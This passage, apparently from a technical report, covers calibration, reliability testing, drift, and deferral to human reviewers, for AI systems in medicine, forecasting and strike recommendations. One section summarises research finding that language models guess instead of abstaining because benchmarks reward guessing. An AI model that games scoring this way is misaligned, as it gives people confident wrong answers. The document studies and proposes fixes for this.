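The harm from a wrong probability depends on how someone uses it. Suppose an officer uses the system in the first table of this section, and a wrong strike does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. By the formula for confidence targets, the officer should strike only when the system's confidence is above 99%, and so acts on the 500 recommendations made at 99.9% confidence.

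Counting each right strike as +1 and each wrong one as −99, the officer expects a total of +450. The actual total, from 490 right strikes and 10 wrong ones, is 490 − 990, or −500. With the corrected figure of 98%, the officer would not have acted and the total would have been zero. Someone whose threshold was 90% would have made the same decisions with either set of figures, because the correction moves none of them across 90%.

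Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, study this kind of loss in general. People who act on perfectly calibrated probabilities get the average result they expect, and could not do better by adjusting the probabilities first. The calibration decision loss (CDL) measures how far an imperfect system falls short of the second property:

CDL = max E[ℓ(p, y) − ℓ(κ(p), y)]

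Here p is the stated probability of an event, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and κ(p) is a corrected probability. The loss to someone who acts as if the probability were true is ℓ, and E is the average over cases. The maximum is over all decisions and the corrections under consideration, so the CDL is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the system instead of correcting it.

Gopalan and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that the CDL is at most twice the ECE, as a share of the stakes. In the officer's case, the stakes are the difference between a right strike and a wrong one, which is 100 units. With the ECE of 1.95%, the limit is 3.9% of the stakes, or 3.9 units per decision. A right strike is worth only one unit, so even a small ECE allows losses much larger than the benefits.

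Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite amount of data is enough to measure the CDL directly if every possible correction is allowed. A system may state thousands of slightly different probabilities, each only once. Some complicated correction would then fit all the past results perfectly, and no one could tell from the data whether it reflected a real pattern or chance. Even limiting the corrections to smooth ones does not solve the problem.

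Considering only corrections that keep the order of the probabilities does make the CDL measurable. With enough data, isotonic regression is then guaranteed to produce a single set of corrected probabilities that does almost as well, for every decision, as the best order-preserving correction designed for that decision. A hospital can therefore correct a sepsis model once and let different wards apply their own thresholds. The guarantee assumes that future patients resemble past ones, and it does not cover errors that only a change in the order would fix.

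### Hurricane forecasts

Weather services have long published the same probability for users who face different consequences. A port may secure its cranes when the chance of a hurricane is 10%, while a city may wait for a much higher chance before ordering an evacuation. Both need the probability to be accurate, and within days everyone can see whether the hurricane struck.

The US National Hurricane Center publishes the chance that an area of disturbed weather will develop into a tropical cyclone, usually in steps of 10%. After each season, it groups these forecasts by stated chance and counts how often a cyclone formed, providing the data for a reliability diagram. Few military or medical systems have such a record, because a rejected strike has no outcome to count and treatment may prevent the event the model predicted.

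The hurricane center's forecast cone is similar to conformal prediction. Forecasters have traditionally drawn it from circles around the storm's predicted positions, each large enough to have contained two-thirds of the center's errors over the previous five years, so a storm's centre should fall outside a given circle about a third of the time. People who treat the edge of the cone as the limit of danger assume far more certainty than the forecasters claim. Dangerous winds and floods can also reach well beyond the centre's path.

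AI models can produce many possible storm tracks with little computing. A cyclone model that Google DeepMind made public in June 2025 generates 50 scenarios for a storm, and forecasters can use the share that hit a city as the probability of a hit. These probabilities can be wrong even when the average track error is low, because the 50 tracks may be too close together. To check, forecasters can mark the area that contains 90% of each storm's tracks and count how often the real storm passes through it.

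Fifty scenarios also limit how precise the probabilities can be. Each scenario counts for 2%, so if all 50 miss a city, forecasters cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. The stated uncertainty can also be too large. If a new model halves the usual track error, a cone based on the previous five years of errors will be much too wide. Forecasters can run the new model on past storms to find its typical errors, as long as its developers kept those storms out of the training data.

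## Testing whether near-certainty has been reached and lasts

A test can expose a bad system much faster than it can confirm a good one. Five errors in the first hundred cases are enough to reject a claim of 99.9% accuracy. A hundred cases without an error are only weak evidence for the claim, because a system that is 99% accurate would produce such a run 37% of the time.

### Counting error-free cases

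Suppose a system has a true success rate s, and its results on different cases are independent. The chance of n correct results in a row is then sⁿ. For 95% statistical confidence, engineers look for the smallest n that would give a system at the edge of the target at most a 5% chance of a perfect run:

sⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(s)

For a 99.9% target, this gives 2,995 cases. Dividing 3 by the permitted error rate gives approximately the same number. The engineers can also plan a longer test that permits one or two errors.

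| Target | No errors allowed | One error allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 cases | 473 cases | 628 cases |
| 99.9% | 2,995 cases | 4,742 cases | 6,294 cases |
| 99.99% | 29,956 cases | 47,437 cases | 62,956 cases |
| Chance that a system with a tenth of the permitted errors passes | 74% | 92% | 97% |

Allowing one error requires about 58% more test cases, but this can be worthwhile because a zero-error test often rejects good systems. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still fail the 2,995-case test for 99.9% accuracy about one time in four.

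Engineers have to fix the number of permitted errors before the test starts. Suppose they plan for none, see one, and then extend the test to 4,742 cases. A system at the edge of the target would pass under this flexible rule 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The 95% confidence level limits how often a system that misses its target would pass the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the chance that the system meets its target, and it is unrelated to the confidence a system displays.

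The independence of test cases matters as much as their number. If 2,995 drone images come from 30 flights, and the detector tends to get all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to having 30 independent cases. Thirty cases without a failure support a success rate of only about 90%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with a model in which one failure can change the chance that the next run fails.

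### Where testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that aircraft and similar systems need. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

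Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

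They also calculate how likely a system that has never failed is to keep working, given no other evidence. If it has run for t hours without failing, its chance of lasting another x hours is t / (t + x). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

Most recommendation systems have much looser targets, and many can meet them in a test. A hospital tool that makes 50 recommendations a day produces 2,995 cases in two months, but a headquarters that makes 50 strike decisions a year would need 60 years to produce as many.

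Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion level in 16 days. Planning tools resemble such systems, except that someone has to judge whether each plan is right. If an expert needs ten minutes per plan, checking 29,956 plans would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

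In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the simulator and the answer key have become more important. They also reject the idea that their argument sets a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. That limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

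### Ways to need fewer cases

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then assumes the least favourable situation that fits the statement. After n clean cases, the probability that the system meets its target is at least:

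θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

Suppose the engineers were aiming for an error rate g of 1 in 10,000, and the highest error rate t they can accept is 1 in 1,000. If they start out 90% sure of having achieved g (θ = 0.9), they need 830 error-free cases to become 95% sure that the error rate is no higher than t. If they start out 10% sure (θ = 0.1), they need 5,710, almost twice as many as in the ordinary zero-error test.

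Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. The ordinary test requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles for someone 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million for someone 10% sure.

The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's past successes are weak evidence for such a figure. If a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, someone with no other evidence should give the next project an (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of success. It takes eight successes to reach 90%, and each counts only if long use has shown that the product met its target.

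Adding a second system helps less than it seems to, because separately written programs, like sensors of the same design, often fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Models trained on the same data are likely to share errors too. A second tool may still make an operation safer, but measuring how often the two fail together takes as long as testing a single system with the same target.

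Engineers can also make a narrower claim, such as that a detector is 99.9% accurate in daylight and clear weather. The detector then has to abstain at night, and using it in new conditions requires new evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has run safely in winter and will now run in summer. Even though they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

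Another approach is to limit the damage while there is little evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method from Bishop and colleagues that starts with a small, restricted deployment and uses each clean period to support a wider one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings so that the software need not be near-perfect, for example by adding a simple, separate safety mechanism.

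Testers can find errors faster by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, and 90% of its errors fall in the 2% of cases with poor data. A tester who picks only those cases finds an error in about 1 of every 22, compared with about 1 in 1,000 when picking at random. But to estimate the overall error rate, the tester has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is and still test plenty of ordinary ones.

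### Errors in the reference answers

All these counts assume that testers know the right answers. If 1 in 200 reference answers is wrong, even a perfect system will seem to make about 15 errors in 2,995 cases. It will score about 99.5%, so the test cannot confirm 99.9% accuracy.

A system can also score higher than its true accuracy if it makes the same mistakes as the reference answers. A model trained on scans labelled by one group of radiologists will tend to repeat their errors. If the same radiologists label the test scans, the errors it repeats will count as correct.

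Rechecking only the cases in which the system and the reference disagree misses the mistakes they share, so testers also have to recheck a random sample of the agreements. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 agreements is wrong takes another 2,995 cases without an error. The recheck should use better evidence where possible, such as a biopsy instead of another opinion on the same scan.

### The Verification Tax

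Checking calibration can take many more cases than checking accuracy. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) calculates how many labelled cases an auditor needs when a system's error rate, e, is low. Wang assumes that the cases are independent and correctly labelled, and that the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy changes by at most L percentage points for each point of stated confidence. Without such a limit, an auditor could infer nothing about accuracy at 99.9% confidence from results at 99.8%.

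Simply detecting miscalibration takes on the order of 1/e cases, where e is the error rate. Suppose a system states 99.9% confidence but is right 99.8% of the time. In 100 cases, an auditor will probably see no errors whether or not the system is calibrated. In 1,000 cases, the auditor can expect two errors instead of one, so a difference starts to appear.

"On the order of" leaves out a multiplier that matters in practice. An auditor who raises an alarm at 15 or more errors in 9,000 cases would detect this doubling about 79% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time, so the requirement in this example is closer to 9/e cases.

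Measuring the size of the calibration error is harder. An auditor who takes cases as they come has to group them into bins, and while wide bins can hide gaps, narrow ones contain too few errors to measure. Chance fluctuations do not cancel out, because the calibration error counts every gap as positive. With m cases, the best choice of bins leaves an uncertainty of roughly:

(L × e / m)^(1/3)

A useful estimate needs an uncertainty no larger than the error rate e, which requires about L/e² cases. If L is 1 and e is 1 in 1,000, estimation takes about a million cases, while detection takes on the order of a thousand. Cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the number of cases needed by a hundred for estimation and by ten for detection.

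An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test may avoid needing most of these extra cases. In Wang's scheme, the auditor uses the first half of the cases to find where the system is overconfident and where it is underconfident, and the second half to measure those gaps. Because the auditor already knows the direction of each gap, chance fluctuations in the second half cancel out. The uncertainty falls to about √(e/m), and the number of cases needed returns to the order of 1/e.

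Wang's proof of this last result is incomplete. It assumes that miscalibration cannot stay close to zero over a wide range of confidence levels, but a limit on how fast miscalibration changes does not rule that out. The saving is still plausible when the gaps are about as small as e, because the auditor can choose a few confidence levels at random and test each one heavily.

The bounds describe the worst case, so they do not show that any particular system is badly calibrated or that every audit needs a million cases. An auditor needs far fewer if the miscalibration follows a simple formula, or if users act only on outputs with 99.9% confidence. In the second case, the auditor can just count errors in that group. Wang's experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematics. One language model supposedly got every question wrong on a two-choice test, probably because of a scoring fault.

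Wang also proves that nobody can guarantee a system's calibration without any known correct answers, even if a very capable model does the checking. A well-calibrated system and a badly calibrated one could produce identical outputs, and only the correct answers would distinguish them. A language model that grades another model's work may still be useful, but people first have to test the grader on cases with known answers.

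### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned from a sepsis prediction tool how far a supplier's figures can differ from local results. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, built the model into its system, and more than half of US hospitals came to use it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 67% of them. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis. The chance that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

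Part of the difference came from the reference answers. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise and not the definition that matters to patients.

The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites ranking scores for the first version that range from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

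The result can also depend on whether evaluators count predictions or patients. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, and many evaluators judge each patient by the highest score. If each prediction for a healthy patient had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of healthy patients would have at least one false alarm over 100 predictions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that hospitals train this version on their own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis, whereas the first used the same formula everywhere. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported ranking scores of 82% to 92% across 227,091 stays in four US health systems. These scores are a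 clear improvement, but results still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

A later review, covered in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, combined earlier studies and found that Epic's sepsis model had an average ranking score of 65%. Epic replied that these studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. The reply is fair, and it shows how quickly an update can make published evidence out of date.

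### Silent trials and hidden outcomes

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but the people making decisions do not see its output. Engineers can test whether it works with late laboratory results and missing fields, and its advice can't affect the outcomes they use to score it. The trial does not show how people will respond to the advice, and it withholds warnings that might have helped. Earlier research links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality, so a hospital should decide in advance how long the trial will last and what results would end it early.

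Once people act on the tool's recommendations, outcomes become harder to interpret. Suppose it raises 200 sepsis alarms, and 100 of those patients would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents 40 cases, only 60 of the 200 patients will have sepsis on record. The share of true alarms then appears to fall from 50% to 30%, although the tool has not changed. Retraining it on these records would train it to treat those 40 patients' warning signs as harmless.

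Following a tool's advice can also hide its errors. If a tool advises sending no ambulance and nobody examines the caller, a missed illness may never enter the records. The ambulance service can look for such errors by following up a random sample of callers, whatever the tool advised. For some minor decisions, it could instead withhold the advice in a random share of cases and compare outcomes with and without it. Withholding advice is harder to justify when there is good evidence that it saves lives.

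### Drift and updates

Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes past test results a poor guide. When errors are rare, a small change in the error rate takes a long time to detect. If a tool with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes 50 recommendations a day, it takes six months to collect the 9,000 cases needed to detect a doubling of that rate. But an alarm set at three or more errors in 500 cases would catch a tenfold rise within ten days 88% of the time.

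Engineers can watch for earlier signs, such as more missing data, a change in average stated confidence or staff rejecting more recommendations. None of these measures accuracy. The supply-chain study showed that standard tests for changed data can raise an alarm even when a model still works well. Wang points out that a monitor trained on old data cannot establish calibration on changed data without new labelled cases.

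A software update raises a similar problem, because the evidence comes from the old version. For the cars that had driven 69 million miles without a death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that engineers need no further miles if they are certain that a new version is no less safe, another 19 million if they are 99% sure, and another 170 million if they are 80% sure. Littlewood and Strigini justify such caution by noting that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one.

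Running the old and new versions on stored cases is an easier first check. Suppose they give different yes-or-no answers in 300 of 100,000 cases, and experts find that the old version was right in 170 of these and the new one in 130. The new version then makes 40 more errors per 100,000 cases. The experts don't need to review the other 99,700 cases for this comparison, because both versions make the same errors there. Stored cases may not include new kinds of input, though, so a substantial update still needs a silent trial.

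### A schedule for one system

Suppose an ambulance service wants a tool that tells dispatchers when a caller needs no ambulance. The tool would give this advice for 200 adults and 20 children a day. The service accepts at most 1 wrong recommendation in 1,000. A recommendation is wrong if the caller needed emergency treatment within 24 hours. The developers think the true error rate is about 1 in 10,000.

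| Stage for adult callers | What the service does | Cases | Time | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored calls | Runs the tool on calls it did not see in training, and has clinicians check the results against hospital records | 6,294 | Depends on the clinicians | Continue if at most two are wrong |
| Silent trial | Runs the tool on live calls without showing dispatchers the advice | 6,294 | 32 days | Continue if at most two are wrong |
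| Limited use | Shows the advice, and has nurses ring back 80 randomly chosen "send none" callers a day | 6,294 | 79 days | Continue if at most two are wrong |
| Routine use | Compares every "send none" call with later hospital records | About 6,000 a month | Continuous | Pause if three or more are wrong in a month |

If the developers are right about the error rate, the tool has about a 92% chance of passing all three tests. A tool that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing any one test. These tests cover only the tool, so the service has to measure separately how many wrong recommendations its dispatchers catch.

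In routine use, a tool with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would trigger a needless pause in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the rule would trigger a pause within a month 94% of the time, after about six callers had received wrong advice. If hospital records showed only half of the errors, that chance would fall to 58%. The service should therefore repeat the nurses' calls every year, and should not wait for the monthly count to investigate a death that follows a "send none" recommendation.

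Children need their own test, because a good result for adults could hide a poor one for them. At 20 cases a day, their silent trial would take 315 days, and until it ends dispatchers should decide about children without the tool. For each update, the service would compare the old and new versions on stored calls and repeat the silent trial if the new version changed more than a few answers.

A 99.99% target would require 62,956 cases at each of the three test stages. The silent trial for adults alone would then take more than ten months, long enough for a new software version or a new winter virus to make the early results out of date.

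## Choosing which cases go to a person

A system that is right 95% of the time can often reach 99.9% accuracy on the cases it answers if it can leave the harder ones to people. Suppose a well-calibrated system receives 10,000 cases and passes each one to a person whenever its confidence is below a set minimum, and that people make the wrong decision in 3% of the cases they receive.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Machine's errors | Machine's accuracy on answered cases | People's errors | Total errors |
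|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 95% | 0 | 500 |
| 80% | 90% | 180 | 98% | 30 | 210 |
| 93% | 80% | 80 | 99% | 60 | 140 |
| 98.5% | 60% | 18 | 99.7% | 120 | 138 |
| 99.6% | 40% | 4 | 99.9% | 180 | 184 |

The first 1,000 cases sent to people contain 320 of the machine's errors, so deferring them is well worthwhile. Reducing coverage from 60% to 40% sends people another 2,000 cases, which removes 14 machine errors but adds 60 human ones. The builder could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy for the last row, although the operation as a whole would make more mistakes than at 99%. Buyers should therefore also ask for the coverage and the total errors.

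### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and passing the case to a person cost c. If the machine's answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should answer only if:

p > 1 − c

The cost c must include both the reviewer's mistakes and their time. If the reviewer's time counted for nothing in the example above, c would be 0.03 and the best minimum confidence would be 97%, which lies between the third and fourth rows. A minimum of 99.9% makes sense only if c is below 0.001, so the reviewer would have to be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases.

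*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. As in the officer's strike decisions, miscalibration matters only if it moves a case across the threshold.

A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off for every possible threshold. Engineers sort test cases from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate for the top case, the top two, and so on up to the full set. If confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, the curve is flat and abstaining does not lower the error rate.

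*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a common summary, the area under the curve, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. That average includes levels nobody would use, so it is more useful to compare systems at the coverage the staff can support. Error rates at low coverage are also estimated from very few errors. For example, four errors in 4,000 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400. Engineers who use the curve to choose a threshold therefore need to confirm that threshold on new cases.

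### A scoring rule that rewards abstaining

Language models often guess when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this partly on how developers test the models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

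They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalties are the same harm ratios as for confidence targets, such as 9 points at 90% and 999 at 99.9%. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3. The rule is equivalent to Chow's with c = 1 − t.

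Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 700 answers, guesses on the other 300 and gets 60 of those right. Under ordinary marking, the second model scores 760 and the first scores 700. With a 90% threshold, the second model loses 9 points for each of its 240 errors and scores −1,400, while the first still scores 700.

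Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, no single policy is best for every use. But the rule only removes the incentive to guess. A model that has 95% confidence in its wrong answers will still give them if the threshold is lower than that. The score also becomes very noisy when the threshold is close to 100%. At a 99.9% threshold, a model that is right 99.95% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring 1,000 on 1,000 questions, but a single error reduces its score to zero.

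### When the person does better

Deferring to a person when the machine is uncertain ignores which cases people are good at. In another invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans of each of three kinds. One policy defers to the radiologist when the machine's confidence is below 95%, and the other defers when the radiologist is more likely than the machine to be right.

| Scan | Machine right | Radiologist right | Defer on uncertainty | Defer to the better judge |
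|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 99% | 97% | Machine | Machine |
| Blurred image | 85% | 75% | Radiologist | Machine |
| Clear image, but the patient's history matters | 96% | 99.5% | Machine | Radiologist |
| All 3,000 scans | | | 90% right | 94.5% right |

To send uncertain cases to a person, engineers can train a model in the usual way and run it on held-out cases with known answers. They then pick the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among the cases the model answers within the target. This method needs no data about the people who will decide the remaining cases.

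Learning to defer trains software to compare the machine with the person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the general aim, which is to send each case to whoever has the lowest expected cost, including any fee for consulting them. An influential training method comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers, and the model gives each entry on the list a probability, q. In its simplest form, training minimises:

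loss = −ln(q_right) − h × ln(q_defer)

Here h is 1 if the person got the training case right and 0 if not. Training on any case raises the probability of the right answer, but only cases that the person got right raise the probability of "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, q_defer becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right, and each answer's q becomes proportional to that answer's chance of being right. The model therefore keeps the blurred scans (85 for the model against 75 for the person) and defers those where history matters (96 against 99.5).

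*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) cites work showing that, with a less flexible model, the method can fail to find a perfect division of labour between model and person even when the model is capable of one.

The larger obstacle is data, since every training case needs a person's answer as well as the correct one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes ways to train with fewer expert answers. But if a machine errs once in 1,000 cases of some kind and a radiologist once in 2,000, it still takes tens of thousands of cases to distinguish their error rates. For near-certain systems, a confidence threshold plus a few written rules about information the machine lacks, such as patient history, is probably more practical.

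### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best medical evidence for sorting cases by risk comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher.

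*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

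| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

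The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the marks and from radiologists knowing the risk score. Every mammogram still went to at least one radiologist, and radiologists often overruled the software. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women. MASAI supports using AI to decide which mammograms get a second reading, at least with this software and in a programme like Sweden's.

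### Ruling out normal chest X-rays

Other researchers have tested whether AI could report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, analysed past X-rays from four Danish hospitals. Vasilev, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, describes a prospective study of routine check-ups in Moscow. The Indian figures below come from Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues' 2026 review of 11 studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

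| | Denmark | Moscow | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 575,549 | 1,012,851 |
| Share abnormal | 72% | 45% | 0.3% |
| Share the AI called normal | 8.5% | 54.8% | 99.8% |
| Abnormal X-rays missed | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) |
| Share of "normal" calls that were wrong | 7.7% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

In India, 99.9% of the AI's "normal" calls were right even though it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, because so few X-rays were abnormal. The Danish tool missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but 1 in 13 of its "normal" calls was wrong. A target for ruling out disease therefore has to limit both the share of sick patients missed and the share of "normal" calls that are wrong.

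The studies also differ in what they count as a miss. The Danish study counted any abnormality, and only one of its ten misses was critical. Radiologists' original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal X-rays. The Moscow study counted clinically significant discrepancies. The review's table shows no false alarms among its more than 575,000 examinations, which is hard to believe if the check was complete. Vasilev and colleagues rated five of the 11 studies, including the Danish and Indian ones, as having a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective.

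A silent trial in Britain gives a more cautious estimate. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running a commercial tool on 63,083 X-rays at five hospital sites over a year. The tool classified 12,422 of them as normal, and expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses among these. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. As a share of those classified as normal, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 400. The experts reviewed only cases where the tool and the radiologist disagreed, so the count excludes findings that both missed.

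A later Danish study provides three points on a real risk-coverage curve. It covered 1,961 patients, of whom 730 had unremarkable chest X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that the tool ruled out 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays when it missed 0.1% of the remarkable ones, 47.1% when it missed 1%, and 52.7% when it missed 2%. Going from 0.1% to 1% cleared about 165 more patients but added 11 misses. Going from 1% to 2% cleared only about 40 more patients and added another 12 misses.

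The AI's mistakes were also worse on average than the radiologists'. When the researchers set the tool to miss as many X-rays as the radiologists did, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. The lead researcher said this was because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account. An AI that replaces radiologists therefore has to miss fewer cases than they do to be as safe.

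### Confident errors

Deferral cannot catch an error that the machine makes with high confidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The share of cancers given the top risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among those found at screening, but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers were probably not yet visible, but under MASAI's rules, more than half of the women who had them would have had only one reader.

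Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues show in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) that a system that learns from reviews can get stuck with a mistaken estimate of its own reliability, because nobody checks the cases it doesn't defer. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look reliable, the system stops deferring those cases and never gets the feedback that would correct it. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of each level's reliability and keeps deferring cases until enough reviews justify trusting the machine with them.

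Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI classifies as normal. The sample has to be large to include significant misses. A 1% sample would be 124 X-rays a year and, at the British miss rate, would probably contain none, while a 10% sample would contain about three.

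### Hard cases and unequal service

Reviewers who receive only deferred cases get harder cases than the reviewers whose accuracy the builders measured. If the people in the first table got 10% of the hardest 2,000 cases wrong instead of 3%, they would make 200 errors instead of 60. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may also lose their sense of what normal looks like. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the list, which uses up part of the time saved. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead adjusts the deferral rule as the reviewer's performance changes and sets lower and upper limits on workload.

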